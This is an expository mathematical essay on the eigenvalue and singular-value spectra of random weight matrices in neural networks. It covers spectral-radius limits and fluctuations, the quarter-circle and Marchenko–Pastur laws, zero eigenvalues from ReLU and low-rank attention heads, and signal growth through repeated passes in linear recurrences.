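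In 1986, Stuart Geman and, independently, Bai and Yin proved estimates for the powers of W. Han (2026), in *Large deviations of the spectral radius of iid subgaussian random matrices*, uses a form of Bai and Yin's result in which, for any fixed k, the spectral norm of Wᵏ is at most k + 2 with probability tending to one as n grows. The spectral radius is then at most (k + 2)^(1/k), which is about 1.17 for k = 20 and 1.05 for k = 100. Choosing a larger k brings this bound as close to 1 as we like.

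### Why a finite variance is enough

The spectral radius tends to 1 whenever the weights are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero and variance 1/n. Geman proved this for weights with many finite moments, and Bai and Yin needed only a finite fourth moment. Bordenave (2016), in *On the spectral radius of a random matrix*, came close to needing only finite variance, and Bordenave, Chafaï and García-Zelada then proved the full result. The spectral norm, by contrast, converges if and only if the fourth moment is finite.

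Suppose that one weight in a matrix of width 1000 is 10, in row 1 and column 2. The spectral norm is then at least 10, but the weight affects the eigenvalues only through loops that bring the signal back to where it started. The direct way back from 1 to 2 is through the weight in row 2 and column 1, which has a typical size of 0.03. This loop multiplies the signal by about 0.3 in two steps, so on its own it gives eigenvalues of modulus √0.3, or about 0.55, well inside the disk.

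A large weight on the diagonal forms a loop by itself and does produce an outlier, but only n of the n² entries are on the diagonal. If the p-th moment is finite, the largest of N draws grows more slowly than N^(1/p). With finite variance, the largest diagonal entry therefore grows more slowly than √n, so it vanishes after division by √n. The same result for all n² entries requires a finite fourth moment. Gaussian and uniform weights have finite moments of every order, so the standard initialisers meet both conditions.

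Bordenave and colleagues don't use norms of powers at all. They study the polynomial q(z) = det(I − zW), which is zero exactly when 1/z is an eigenvalue. An eigenvalue outside the unit disk would therefore show up as a zero of q inside it. Near z = 0,

q(z) = exp(−Σ tr(Wᵏ) zᵏ/k), with k running from 1 to infinity,

where tr(Wᵏ), the sum of the diagonal entries of Wᵏ, is also the sum of the k-th powers of the eigenvalues. For each fixed k this trace has a Gaussian limit with variance k, plus, for real weights, a mean of 1 when k is even. So tr(W²⁰) is typically around 4 or 5 in size, while an eigenvalue at 1.5 would add 1.5²⁰ = 3325 to it. For real weights, the limit of q is √(1 − z²) times the exponential of a random function. An exponential is never zero, and √(1 − z²) is zero only at 1 and −1, on the edge of the disk, so q has no zeros further in.

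The proof needs only a finite variance because the coefficients of q are sums of determinants of smaller blocks of W, and no product in a determinant contains the same weight twice. It shows that, as the matrix grows, the probability that the spectral radius differs from 1 by more than any fixed margin tends to zero. Whether the radius also converges with probability one when only the variance is finite was still an open problem at the time of the paper.

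### Just outside the disk

Alt and colleagues showed that the spectral radius is within about 1/√n of its limit, up to an arbitrarily small power of n. For Gaussian matrices we have a more exact formula, which Brian Rider proved for complex entries and Rider and Christopher Sinclair for real ones. It is

spectral radius ≈ 1 + √(γ/(4n)) + G/√(4nγ), where γ = ln n − 2 ln ln n − ln 2π.

Here G is a random number whose distribution approaches a limit as n grows. For complex entries, the probability that G is at most t tends to exp(−e⁻ᵗ), the Gumbel distribution, which often describes the maximum of many independent draws. For real entries, it tends to exp(−½e⁻ᵗ).

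At n = 1000, γ is 1.20, so the spectral radius is about 1 + 0.017 + 0.014 G. For real weights, G averages −0.12, so the mean spectral radius is 1.016, and nine matrices in ten have a spectral radius between 0.99 and 1.05. At n = 4096, the mean is 1.011.

The order of magnitude follows from the blurred edge of the disk. At a small distance s outside the rim, the density of eigenvalues has fallen roughly by a factor of exp(−2ns²). About √n eigenvalues near the rim fluctuate almost independently, because eigenvalues more than a few multiples of 1/√n apart hardly affect one another. The outermost one is therefore where exp(−2ns²) is about 1/√n, which gives s = √(ln n/(4n)), the leading part of the formula. Cipolloni, Erdős and Xu (2026), in *Universality of extremal eigenvalues of large random matrices*, likewise describe the spectral radius as a maximum over about √n eigenvalues just outside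 the disk. In the complex Gaussian case the expected number outside is √(n/2π), or about 13 at n = 1000, so eigenvalues slightly outside the circle don't mean that the matrix is faulty.

The formula converges slowly. *Universality of the convergence rate for spectral radius*, by Hu and Ma (2025), proves that for complex entries the largest error in the Gumbel probabilities is about 2 ln ln n/(e ln n), which is 0.21 at n = 1000 and still 0.14 at a million. The error in the radius itself is small, however. Eric Kostlan observed that for a complex Gaussian matrix, the set of values n|λ|² has the same distribution as a set of n independent gamma variables with shape parameters 1 to n. This gives a median spectral radius of 1.026 at n = 1000, compared with 1.023 from the formula.

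The largest real part has a similar formula, for which *Precise asymptotics for the spectral radius of a large random matrix* (Cipolloni, Erdős and Xu, 2023) gives γ as (ln n)/2 − (5/2) ln ln n − (1/2) ln(2π⁴). This formula is far less practical because γ is negative, and so has no real square root, until n reaches roughly 700 million.

For non-Gaussian weights, Cipolloni and colleagues proved in 2023 that the spectral radius is within order 1/√(n ln n) of 1 + √(γ/(4n)), and this error is the same size as the Gumbel term. In 2026 they proved the Gumbel law itself for complex entries of any distribution with suitable moments, but left real entries to future work. For uniform Xavier weights, which are real, we therefore know the spectral radius to this precision but have no proof yet that its fluctuations follow the Gumbel law.

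In 1972 the ecologist Robert May asked when a large system with random interactions is stable, which depends on the eigenvalue with the largest real part. Cipolloni and colleagues note that he found the right threshold, a variance of 1/n, but got the width of the transition wrong because he reasoned from the singular values instead of the eigenvalues.

### The chance of a much larger radius

The Gumbel formula covers deviations that shrink as n grows. For a fixed r above 1, Han proves that for real weights the probability of a spectral radius above r falls as

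exp(−n(r² − 1 − 2 ln r)/2),

up to factors that change more slowly than exponentially in n. Xu and Zeng had already shown this for Gaussian matrices. Han's theorem covers any symmetric distribution whose even moments, after scaling to variance 1, are no larger than those of a standard Gaussian. The uniform distribution qualifies. Scaled to variance 1, it lives on the interval from −√3 to √3, so its moment of order 2m is at most 3ᵐ⁻¹, while the Gaussian one is 1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2m − 1). Random signs qualify as well.

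For r = 1.1 the bracket is 1.21 − 1 − 0.1906 = 0.0194. At n = 1000 the exponent is −9.7 and the probability is about 6 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 16,000. At n = 4096 the probability is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸. For r = 1.05 at n = 1000 the expression gives 9 per cent and the Gumbel formula gives 5 per cent, so the two roughly agree where their ranges meet.

The terms come from the condition Wv = rv for a real eigenvalue r and its unit eigenvector v. For a fixed v, the entries of Wv are independent Gaussians with variance 1/n, so the density of Wv at rv contains the factor exp(−nr²/2). The other terms, exp(n/2 + n ln r), account for v being free to point in any direction. Han's proof for other distributions follows the same idea. It gives extra probability to matrices for which Wv is close to rv, shows that an eigenvalue near r is then typical, and calculates how unlikely such matrices were originally. For complex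 entries the exponent doubles and matches the decay exponent of the average eigenvalue density outside the disk.

If the weight distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian, large radii can be much more likely. In Han's example, each weight, before division by √n, is drawn from a Gaussian with variance 4/7 with probability 7/8, and from a Gaussian with variance 4 otherwise. The overall variance is still 1, so the disk doesn't change. But the probability of a spectral radius of 2 or more falls no faster than exp(−0.5n), compared with exp(−0.81n) for Gaussian weights, because a single large weight on the diagonal is enough to produce an eigenvalue of that size.

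A small spectral radius is far less likely than a large one, because it requires all n eigenvalues to be small, while a single large eigenvalue is enough to make the radius large. For weights with a bounded density, such as Gaussian or uniform weights, Han proves that the probability of a radius below a fixed r < 1 is at most exp(−cn²), where c > 0 depends on r and the distribution.

### The textbook value of √n

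*Eigendecompositions* states that a large random n × n matrix with independent Gaussian entries of mean 0 and variance 1 has a largest eigenvalue of about √n on average, and cites the circular law as the reason. The value is right if "largest" means largest in modulus. Entries of variance 1 are Xavier weights multiplied by √n, so the disk has radius √n instead of 1. However, the circular law shows only that the largest modulus is at least about √n, and the upper limit requires the theorems above.

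For n = 1000, 31.6 is both the Frobenius norm of a Xavier matrix and the spectral radius of a matrix with unit-variance entries. These are different quantities, and the unit-variance matrix has a Frobenius norm of 1000.

The chapter illustrates the rule with matrices of width 5, for which √n is 2.24, but this width is too small for the rule to be reliable. The NumPy code prints a largest modulus of 1.97 and the PyTorch code prints 2.45. The TensorFlow code prints 4.68, but it calls a routine meant for symmetric matrices, which reads only the lower half of the matrix and mirrors it. The matrix on the page actually has a largest modulus of about 3.73.

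## In what sense do many eigenvalues sit near zero?

Few eigenvalues lie close to zero in the complex plane. Under the circular law, they are spread evenly over a disk of radius g, so the share within distance r of the centre is the ratio of two areas, (r/g)². In a Xavier matrix of width 1000, about 10 of the 1000 eigenvalues lie within 0.1 of zero, and half lie farther out than 0.71. The impression that many sit near zero comes partly from plots of the eigenvalues' real parts, the singular values or the squared singular values, and partly from layers that have many eigenvalues exactly equal to zero.

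For a large matrix with g = 1, these numbers have the following distributions.

| Quantity | Range | Density | Share up to 0.1 | Share up to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulus ρ of an eigenvalue | 0 to 1 | 2ρ | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| Size x of an eigenvalue's real part | 0 to 1 | (4/π)√(1 − x²) | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Singular value s | 0 to 2 | (1/π)√(4 − s²) | 6.4% | 0.64% |
| Squared singular value t | 0 to 4 | (1/2π)√(4/t − 1) | 20% | 6.4% |

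### Counting by modulus

A ring of radius ρ and width dρ has area 2πρ dρ, and the whole disk has area π, so the ring holds a share 2ρ dρ of the eigenvalues. The density of the modulus is therefore 2ρ, and a histogram of the moduli rises linearly from zero at the centre of the disk to a peak at the edge. Bordenave and Chafaï print this density as ½ρ, which must be a slip, because ½ρ integrates to 1/4 rather than 1 over the interval from 0 to 1.

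For complex Gaussian weights, the expected number of eigenvalues within distance r of zero can be calculated at finite width from Kostlan's gamma variables for n|λ|². *How many eigenvalues of a random matrix are real* (Edelman, Kostlan and Shub, 1994) presents these as chi-square variables. The k-th variable is below m = nr² with the same probability that a Poisson variable with mean m is at least k. Adding these probabilities over k gives the Poisson mean, m, so the expected count is 10 at n = 1000 and r = 0.1. The standard deviation is 1.3, compared with 3.1 for 1000 independent, uniformly distributed points in the disk, because repulsion between eigenvalues makes the count vary less. For real weights the expected count is also about 10, of which 2.5 on average lie exactly on the real axis.

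The share of eigenvalues within a fixed distance of zero depends on the gain, g. The GPT-2 reproduction with g = 0.55 has 3.3 per cent of its eigenvalues within 0.1 of zero, or 25 of 768. The matrix at the end of each of its attention steps starts at g = 0.11 and has 78 per cent within that distance, or 600 of 768. The eigenvalues of that matrix still fill their disk evenly, and most are small only because the disk's radius is about 0.11.

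### Real parts

The eigenvalues with a real part close to x lie in a thin vertical strip through the disk. At g = 1, the strip's height is the length of the chord at x, 2√(1 − x²), and dividing by the disk's area gives the density

(2/π)√(1 − x²), for x between −1 and 1.

The density of the eigenvalues' real parts is a semicircle, up to vertical scale. It is highest at x = 0 because the disc's longest vertical chord passes through its centre. The imaginary parts have the same distribution.

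The density of the real parts has only a gentle peak at zero, where it is 0.64, against 0.5 if they were spread evenly. This accounts only for the difference between 10 per cent and 12.7 per cent in the table. Most of the contrast with the moduli arises because the strip of small real parts has a much larger area than the disk of small moduli. The strip includes eigenvalues such as 0.05 + 0.9i, which is far from zero. At width 1000, it holds about 127 eigenvalues, and only about 10 of these have a modulus below 0.1.

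Readers can easily mistake a histogram of the real parts for a histogram of the eigenvalues, because plotting code that converts complex numbers to real ones usually drops the imaginary part. For a real matrix, a histogram of the imaginary parts with narrow bins has an extra peak at zero, because all the real eigenvalues fall into that bin.

### Singular values and their squares

We can find the distribution of the singular values by averaging their powers. The squared singular values are the eigenvalues of WWᵀ, so the average of s²ᵖ is the trace of (WWᵀ)ᵖ divided by n. For p = 2, the trace is the sum of

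Wᵢⱼ Wₖⱼ Wₖₗ Wᵢₗ

over all i, j, k and l. The weights are independent with mean 0, so a product averages to zero unless its weights match in pairs, which happens when i = k or when j = l. Each of these conditions leaves n³ products with mean 1/n², and the few products that meet both don't matter for large n. The trace is therefore about 2n, and the average of s⁴ is 2. The same kind of count gives 1 for p = 1, 5 for p = 3 and 14 for p = 4. These are the Catalan numbers.

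The semicircle density √(4 − x²)/(2π) on the interval from −2 to 2 has these even moments, and the moments of a distribution on a bounded interval determine it. The singular values therefore follow this semicircle with its negative half folded onto the positive half, which doubles the density to √(4 − s²)/π. Bordenave and Chafaï state this result, the quarter-circle law, for independent weights from any distribution with finite variance. Like the semicircle, the density is highest at zero, but only modestly so. An even spread from 0 to 2 would put 5 per cent of the singular values below 0.1, and the quarter-circle law puts 6.4 per cent there.

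Squaring produces a much sharper peak. The singular values between 0 and 0.1 become squared values between 0 and 0.01, so the same number of values has to fit into a tenth of the space. In general, the density of t = s² is the density of s divided by 2s, which gives

√(4/t − 1)/(2π), for t between 0 and 4.

This is the Marchenko–Pastur law for a square matrix, and Tao and colleagues give the same formula in a 2009 paper on the smallest singular values. The density grows without limit near t = 0, approximately as 1/(π√t). In a histogram with bins of width 0.1, the first bin holds 20 per cent of the values and the second holds 8 per cent.

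The singular values can cluster near zero while the eigenvalue moduli don't, because the two sets have the same product. For a large Xavier matrix, both have a geometric mean of e^(−1/2), or about 0.61. The singular values extend up to 2 and the moduli only up to 1, so there must also be more small singular values to keep the products equal. Bordenave and Chafaï derive from Weyl's inequalities that the sum of the squared moduli never exceeds the sum of the squared singular values. The two sums are equal for a normal matrix, because every modulus equals a singular value. In a large Xavier matrix, the average squared singular value is 1 and the average squared modulus is only ½.

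### Symmetric random matrices

Symmetric matrices are normal, so their eigenvalues crowd near zero just as their singular values do. Suppose that the entries on and above the diagonal are independent with mean 0 and variance 1/n, and the entries below mirror them. All eigenvalues are then real, and by Wigner's semicircle law they have density √(4 − x²)/(2π) on the interval from −2 to 2. Rudelson and Vershynin note that this law, like the Marchenko–Pastur law, holds for any distribution of the entries with the right mean and variance.

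At width 1000, about 64 eigenvalues of the symmetric matrix lie within 0.1 of zero, compared with 10 for a matrix with independent entries. This is mainly because the number of eigenvalues within a small distance r of zero grows like r when they lie on a line, but like r² when they are spread over a plane.

### The smallest singular value and the condition number

The smallest singular value is also much closer to zero than the smallest eigenvalue modulus, because singular values lie on a line and eigenvalues lie in a plane. The singular values of a Xavier matrix have density 2/π at zero, so about 2ns/π of them lie below a small number s. This count reaches 1 at s = π/(2n), so the smallest singular value is of order 1/n. About nr² eigenvalues have modulus below r, and this count reaches 1 at r = 1/√n. At width 1000, the smallest singular value is therefore about 0.0016 and the smallest eigenvalue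 modulus about 0.032.

The order of the smallest singular value has been a question since the 1940s, when John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine studied the accuracy of solving large systems of equations by computer. For entries of variance 1, they expected the smallest singular value to be around 1/√n, which corresponds to 1/n after scaling to Xavier weights. Alan Edelman proved this for Gaussian entries. In our scaling, his result as Rudelson and Vershynin state it is

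P(smallest singular value ≤ ε/n) → 1 − exp(−ε − ε²/2).

The median is therefore 0.54/n, or 0.00054 at width 1000.

Rudelson and Vershynin (2008), in *The least singular value of a random square matrix is O(n^{-1/2})*, prove the upper bound for other distributions with a construction that also shows where such a small value comes from. They subtract from the first column of W its projection onto the space spanned by the other n − 1 columns. The remainder has a length of about 1/√n because only one direction is perpendicular to all the other columns. It equals Wc, where the first entry of the vector c is 1 and the others are minus the coefficients that give the projection. The length of c is at least of order √n, so W shrinks c by a factor at least of order n.

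The proof needs only a finite fourth moment, as does the matching lower bound, which the same two researchers had proved earlier. Tao and colleagues prove that Edelman's limiting distribution holds for all entry distributions that meet stronger moment conditions. In their test with 1000 matrices of width 100, the curves for random signs and for Gaussian entries were already close.

The condition number κ is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. It measures how much a small relative error can grow when we solve Wx = b for x. Both singular values are proportional to the gain, so κ doesn't depend on it. The largest singular value is close to 2, and Edelman's law then gives

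P(κ < yn) → exp(−2/y − 2/y²).

The corresponding formula in the paper by Tao and colleagues has a misprint. For the probability that κ/(2n) is at least t, the upper limit of the integral should be 1/t², not t, because the probability must fall as t grows.

*Random matrix theory* (Edelman and Rao, 2005) compares the true probabilities for the condition number κ with several rules of thumb that von Neumann and his colleagues used. The mean of κ is infinite, because the chance that κ exceeds yn falls only like 2/y, whereas one rule put the mean at about n. The probability that κ is below n is only 0.02. The probability that it is below 10n is 0.80, though another rule treated this as almost certain. The median is 3.7n, so a Xavier matrix of width 1000 typically doubles the length of some vector and shrinks another by a factor of about 1,800.

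A matrix of independent Gaussian or uniform weights is invertible with probability one, so none of its eigenvalues or singular values is exactly zero. Exact zeros come from other parts of the network.

### ReLU makes half the eigenvalues zero

A ReLU layer without biases maps an input x to ReLU(Wx). Its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, is DW, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit whose weighted sum is positive and 0s elsewhere on the diagonal. The weights are symmetric about zero, so each unit is active with probability ½ for any fixed nonzero input. At width 1000, D keeps 500 rows of W on average, with a standard deviation of 16, and zeroes the rest.

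If we number the k active units first, the Jacobian takes the form

| | Columns of active units | Columns of inactive units |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of active units | A | B |
| Rows of inactive units | 0 | 0 |

where A is the k by k block of weights between active units. The determinant of a matrix in this form splits into two factors:

det(DW − zI) = (−z)ⁿ⁻ᵏ det(A − zI).

The Jacobian therefore has n − k eigenvalues equal to zero, and the others are the eigenvalues of A. B affects the singular values but not the eigenvalues.

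A is a square random matrix of width about n/2. With He weights of variance 2/n, its gain is √(2/n) × √(n/2) = 1, so its eigenvalues fill the unit disk, following the circular law as before. With Xavier weights, the disk's radius is 0.71. For a He layer of width 1000, we expect half the eigenvalues, 500, to be exactly zero and 5 more to lie within 0.1 of zero.

The calculation treats A as if its weights were independent of D, which isn't quite true because D depends on the signs of Wx. For Gaussian weights, each row can be split into a part along x and a part perpendicular to x. The perpendicular part is independent of the sign, so it keeps its distribution. The part along x is positive in every active row, whereas in an ordinary random matrix its sign would vary. Correcting for this changes A by a rank-one matrix, which doesn't affect the limiting distribution. The change could still add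 an outlier, but with He weights the eigenvalue it would contribute is at most about 0.56, which lies inside the disk, so no outlier appears.

Half of the Jacobian's singular values are also zero. The rest are separated from zero by a gap, whereas the nonzero eigenvalues extend all the way to the centre. These nonzero singular values come from a rectangular matrix with n/2 rows and n columns, so they follow the Marchenko–Pastur law for rectangular matrices. With He weights, they lie between √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41 and √2 + 1 ≈ 2.41.

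He's gain of √2 is also the critical value for ReLU in *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks through Partial Jacobians* (2021). At this gain, the mean squared singular value of the layer's Jacobian is 1, while at g = 1 it is ½. For a stack of L layers with g = 1, *Genus expansion for non-linear random matrix ensembles with applications to neural networks* (2024) gives a mean of 1/2ᴸ, and the spectrum of their product is far more concentrated at zero than that of any single layer.

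A leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a small slope a instead of replacing them with zero, so the layer's Jacobian has no eigenvalues exactly at zero. The critical gain is √(2/(1 + a²)), and the eigenvalues again fill a disk of radius 1, but not evenly. With a slope of 0.01, about half still lie within 0.1 of zero. On a plot, they would look almost the same as those of a ReLU layer, even though the Jacobian is invertible.

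Widening the layer removes the exact zeros. The feedforward block of a transformer maps a vector of width d to a larger width m, applies the activation function, and maps the result back to width d. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, studies the d by d Jacobian of this block at initialisation. ReLU keeps about m/2 rows of the first matrix, and these can span all d directions only if m is at least 2d. With m = d, half the eigenvalues are still zero. At m = 2d the Jacobian reaches full rank, but the squared singular values of the kept rows extend down to zero. At m = 4d, the width transformers commonly use, these squared singular values lie between 0.09 and 2.9 when scaled to an average of 1.

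Everett confirmed this with simulated matrices of width d = 512, whose spectra matched the Marchenko–Pastur law. For GELU and SiLU, smooth relatives of ReLU, the same calculation is only approximate and gives thresholds of about 2.2d and 2.6d. The rank argument also requires the second matrix to be independent of the surviving rows, which is true before training because the two matrices are drawn separately.

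### Low rank

An attention head, the part of a transformer that sets how much each position in a text draws on each other position, produces even more zero eigenvalues. In GPT-2, a head multiplies the 768-dimensional vector at one position by a query matrix Q and the vector at the other by a key matrix K, each with 64 rows and 768 columns. The score for the pair is the dot product of the two results, so it depends on Q and K only through the 768 by 768 matrix QᵀK. Because Q and K have only 64 rows, QᵀK has rank at most 64, and at least 768 − 64 = 704 of its eigenvalues are zero.

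*Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a blog post about trained models, shows the resulting peak in the heads of GPT-2. It plots squared singular values, 704 of which are also zero, and leaves the bin at zero out of the colour scale when comparing heads. Training can't remove these zeros because they follow from the shapes of Q and K. After training, a clear gap separates them from the other 64 values in most heads, but the gap closes in a minority, mainly in the earliest layers.

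The remaining eigenvalues of QᵀK are those of the 64 by 64 matrix KQᵀ, because the products AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues. Suppose the weights of Q and K have variance 1/768, as they do if Xavier initialisation treats the 12 heads' queries as one square matrix and their keys as another. Each entry of KQᵀ is then a sum of 768 products and has variance 1/768. The entries are nearly independent, so the eigenvalues fill a disk of radius √(64/768) = 0.29 almost evenly. About 8 of the 64 lie within 0.1 of zero, which brings the total to about 712 of 768 when we include the 704 exact zeros. With GPT-2's standard deviation of 0.02, the radius is only 0.09, so practically all 768 eigenvalues lie within 0.1 of zero.

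The nonzero singular values of QᵀK are much larger than its eigenvalues. When the entries of Q and K have variance 1/768, all the singular values of Q and K lie between about 0.71 and 1.29, so the nonzero singular values of QᵀK lie between about 0.51 and 1.66. The head can therefore respond strongly to some pairs of vectors even though no eigenvalue of its matrix has an absolute value much above 0.29.

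## What does the spectrum say about a signal that passes through the matrix once, or repeatedly?

The singular values determine how one pass through a weight matrix changes a signal's length. If the signal keeps passing through the same matrix, its rate of growth or decay eventually depends only on the largest eigenvalue modulus. After an intermediate number of passes, the length also depends on the angles between the eigenvectors, which neither the singular values nor the eigenvalues determine.

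### One pass

The variance argument behind the Xavier rule also gives the mean squared length of the output when a random n × n matrix W of gain g multiplies a fixed vector x. Each of the n entries of Wx has mean 0 and variance g²|x|²/n, so the squared length of Wx has mean g²|x|². This calculation does not use the eigenvalues of W.

When the matrix is large, the squared length of Wx in a single draw is close to its mean. For Gaussian weights, the entries of Wx are independent Gaussians, and the squared length has a relative standard deviation of √(2/n). At width 1000 this is 4.5 per cent, which corresponds to about 2.2 per cent for the length. A Xavier matrix of that width therefore almost always changes the length of a given vector by less than 7 per cent.

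A random vector has a component of about 1/√n of its length along each of the n singular directions, so the matrix multiplies its squared length by roughly the average squared singular value, g². Some vectors change length far more than this, but before training the input doesn't depend on the weights, so it is unlikely to line up with any of these directions.

### Why the length survives when the eigenvalues shrink

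At g = 1, the squared length of a typical vector stays the same when it is multiplied by W, even though nearly all the eigenvalues have a modulus below 1. If we write x as a sum of eigenvectors, x = Σ cⱼvⱼ, then Wx = Σ cⱼλⱼvⱼ, and almost every term is shorter than before. The average of |λ|² over the disk is ½, so if the eigenvectors were orthogonal, the squared length would halve by Pythagoras' theorem. It doesn't halve because the eigenvectors are not orthogonal.

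We can see why in the 2 by 2 matrix W that sends (x, y) to (y, x/4). Its eigenvectors are (1, 0.5), with eigenvalue 0.5, and (1, −0.5), with eigenvalue −0.5. The vector (0, 1) is the first eigenvector minus the second. Both eigenvectors are longer than (0, 1), but their horizontal parts cancel when we subtract. W halves both eigenvectors and reverses the second, so their horizontal parts now add up. The result is (1, 0), which still has length 1.

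The same happens in a large random matrix, with many more terms. In the triangular form UTU* that led to the eigenvalue density, the squared entries of T add up to n on average, like those of W. For complex Gaussian weights, the entries of T above the diagonal are independent Gaussians with variance 1/n, a fact Mehlig and Chalker use in *Statistical properties of eigenvectors in non-Hermitian Gaussian random matrix ensembles*. These n(n − 1)/2 entries contribute (n − 1)/2 to the sum, and the eigenvalues on the diagonal contribute the other (n + 1)/2. For a normal matrix, the entries of T above the diagonal are all zero, so about half of the mean squared length after one pass comes from non-normality.

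Chalker and Mehlig, in *Eigenvector statistics in non-Hermitian random matrix ensembles*, measure the non-normality with eigenvector overlaps. Each eigenvalue λⱼ has a right eigenvector rⱼ, for which Wrⱼ = λⱼrⱼ, and a left eigenvector lⱼ, a row vector for which lⱼW = λⱼlⱼ. We scale them so that lⱼrⱼ = 1. The coefficient of rⱼ in the expansion of x is then lⱼx, which can be large if lⱼ is long. The overlap of eigenvalues j and k is

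Oⱼₖ = ⟨lⱼ, lₖ⟩⟨rₖ, rⱼ⟩,

where the angle brackets denote inner products. A normal matrix has Oⱼⱼ = 1 and all other overlaps equal to 0. For any matrix with distinct eigenvalues, the overlaps in each row add up to 1, and the average squared length of Wx over all unit vectors x is

(1/n) Σ Oⱼₖ λⱼ λ̄ₖ, summed over all j and k.

In the 2 by 2 example, the diagonal overlaps are 1.5625 and the off-diagonal overlaps are −0.5625. The formula gives 0.53, the average of the squared singular values, 1 and 1/16.

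For complex Gaussian weights with g = 1, Chalker and Mehlig found that an eigenvalue at z has a mean diagonal overlap of about

n(1 − |z|²).

The overlap is greatest at the centre of the disk and small compared with n at the rim. At width 1000 it averages 1000 at the centre, 750 at modulus 0.5 and 190 at modulus 0.9. The cosine of the angle between the left and right eigenvectors is 1/√Oⱼⱼ, so near the centre they are typically about 88 degrees apart. Independent random directions would be almost as far apart. Each row of overlaps adds up to 1, so negative overlaps must cancel the large diagonal values. The overlap between neighbouring eigenvalues is about −n.

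These are averages, and individual overlaps vary a lot. They become very large when two eigenvalues nearly coincide. At n = 2, where the distribution is known exactly, the variance is infinite. Chen, Xiao and Ryu (2026) derive overlap formulas for large matrices in ten symmetry classes in *Universal Eigenvector Statistics of Non-Hermitian Random Matrices*.

The overlaps also determine how far the eigenvalues move when the weights change. Chalker and Mehlig mix two independent random matrices as W = W₁ cos θ + W₂ sin θ and find that an eigenvalue's mean square speed as θ changes is its overlap divided by n. At width 1000, changing θ from 0 to 0.01 moves an eigenvalue near the centre by about 0.01, a third of the distance to its neighbour. The same change moves an eigenvalue of a symmetric random matrix by only about 0.0003. The disk as a whole hardly changes because the eigenvalues at its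 rim barely move.

Two matrices can therefore have the same eigenvalues and respond very differently to small changes. Gudowska-Nowak, Nowak and colleagues (*From synaptic interactions to collective dynamics in random neuronal networks models*, 2018) studied the network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons from which Rajan and Abbott had removed the outlier eigenvalues by making each row sum to zero. This balancing did not move the other eigenvalues but increased their sensitivity, √Oⱼⱼ, by several orders of magnitude.

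### Many passes through the same matrix

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time. It keeps a hidden state, a vector that carries information from earlier items, and multiplies this state by the same weight matrix W at every step. If we leave out the activation function and the later inputs, an initial state x becomes Wᵏx after k steps.

If W had orthogonal eigenvectors, the mean squared length of Wᵏx would be the average of |λ|²ᵏ. For eigenvalues spread evenly over a disk of radius 1, that average is the integral of 2ρ × ρ²ᵏ from 0 to 1, which equals 1/(k + 1). *Revisiting Glorot Initialization for Long-Range Linear Recurrences* (Bar, Seleznova and colleagues, 2025) calculates the average at finite width for complex Gaussian weights, including the eigenvalues just outside the disk. This average is a lower bound on the true mean squared length. *How Long Does Infinite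 Width Last?* (Seleznova, 2026) derives the exact mean. The same formula gave the Frobenius norms of powers in the bound on the spectral radius.

| Passes k | Average of \|λ\|²ᵏ over an even disk | The same average at n = 1000 | Mean squared length of Wᵏx at n = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.059 | 1.01 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.069 | 1.29 |
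| 100 | 0.010 | 1.3 | 14.2 |

After 10 passes, the signal has more than ten times the mean squared length that the moduli alone would suggest. The mean stays at 1 as long as k is well below √n, and if k = c√n, it tends to

2 sinh(c²/2)/c²

as n grows. This is 1.04 for c = 1, 1.8 for c = 2 and 10 for c = 3. At width 1000, these values of c correspond to 32, 63 and 95 passes.

The spacing of the eigenvalues suggests why √n is the relevant scale for the number of passes, k. Neighbouring eigenvalues are about 1/√n apart, so their k-th powers differ by a relative amount of about k/√n. While this difference is small, k passes through W scale neighbouring eigenvectors by almost the same factor, and their large coefficients continue to cancel. Once k exceeds √n, the cancellation breaks down and the eigenvalues outside the disk start to dominate the mean.

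Seleznova and Dörnemann (2026), in *Large Powers of Ginibre Matrices*, show that the mean is nevertheless related exactly to the eigenvalues. Write the squared modulus of tr(Wᵏ⁺¹) as a sum over pairs of closed loops, each with k + 1 steps. For complex Gaussian weights, only terms in which the weights of one loop match those of the other survive averaging. Pick one weight in the first loop. It has k + 1 possible partners in the second, each match contributes a factor 1/n, and removing the matched pair leaves two paths of k steps with the same endpoints. Those paths are the terms in the squared Frobenius norm of Wᵏ, so

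mean of |tr(Wᵏ⁺¹)|² = (k + 1) × mean squared length of Wᵏx, for a random unit vector x.

For small k, the trace on the left has mean square k + 1, so the mean squared length is 1. The trace is the sum of λᵏ⁺¹ over the eigenvalues λ, so its size depends on how these powers cancel as well as on their moduli.

The singular values of W don't determine the result of repeated passes either. A symmetric random matrix with weights of variance 1/n follows the same quarter-circle law as a Xavier matrix and also preserves the length of a typical vector in one pass. But it is normal, so the mean squared length of a unit vector after k passes is the average of λ²ᵏ, which is the k-th Catalan number. After 10 passes this is 16,796, compared with 1 for the Xavier matrix.

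The exact formula applies to complex Gaussian weights. For real Gaussian weights, Seleznova proves that the mean squared length is at least as large, and it was larger in her simulations. Gradients passing backwards through a linear recurrence grow in the same way, because they pass through the conjugate transpose of W, which has the same distribution. She also simulated recurrent networks with ReLU and leaky ReLU, scaling the weights to preserve the mean square at infinite width, and the signals grew even faster than in the linear network. When she drew a new matrix for each step, they stayed close to their original size.

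### Transient growth

Individual vectors can behave differently from the averages above. With g = 0.9, every eigenvalue of a large matrix has a modulus of about 0.9 or less, and a typical vector shrinks from the first pass. But the spectral norm is about 1.8, so some vector nearly doubles in length before it decays. The shift matrix, which has ones just above the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, is an extreme case. All its eigenvalues are zero, but at n = 100 the last basis vector keeps its full length for 99 passes and becomes zero on the hundredth.

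Chalker and Mehlig studied a continuous version in which a vector u changes at the rate (W − I)u. At g = 1, the eigenvalues of W − I fill a disk that lies to the left of zero and touches it, so nearly all the modes decay. For times t well below √n, Mehlig and Chalker derive that the mean squared length of u falls like 1/√(4πt). With the same eigenvalues but orthogonal eigenvectors, it would fall like 1/√(4πt³), which is smaller by a factor of t. At t = 10, it would be about 0.009 instead of 0.09.

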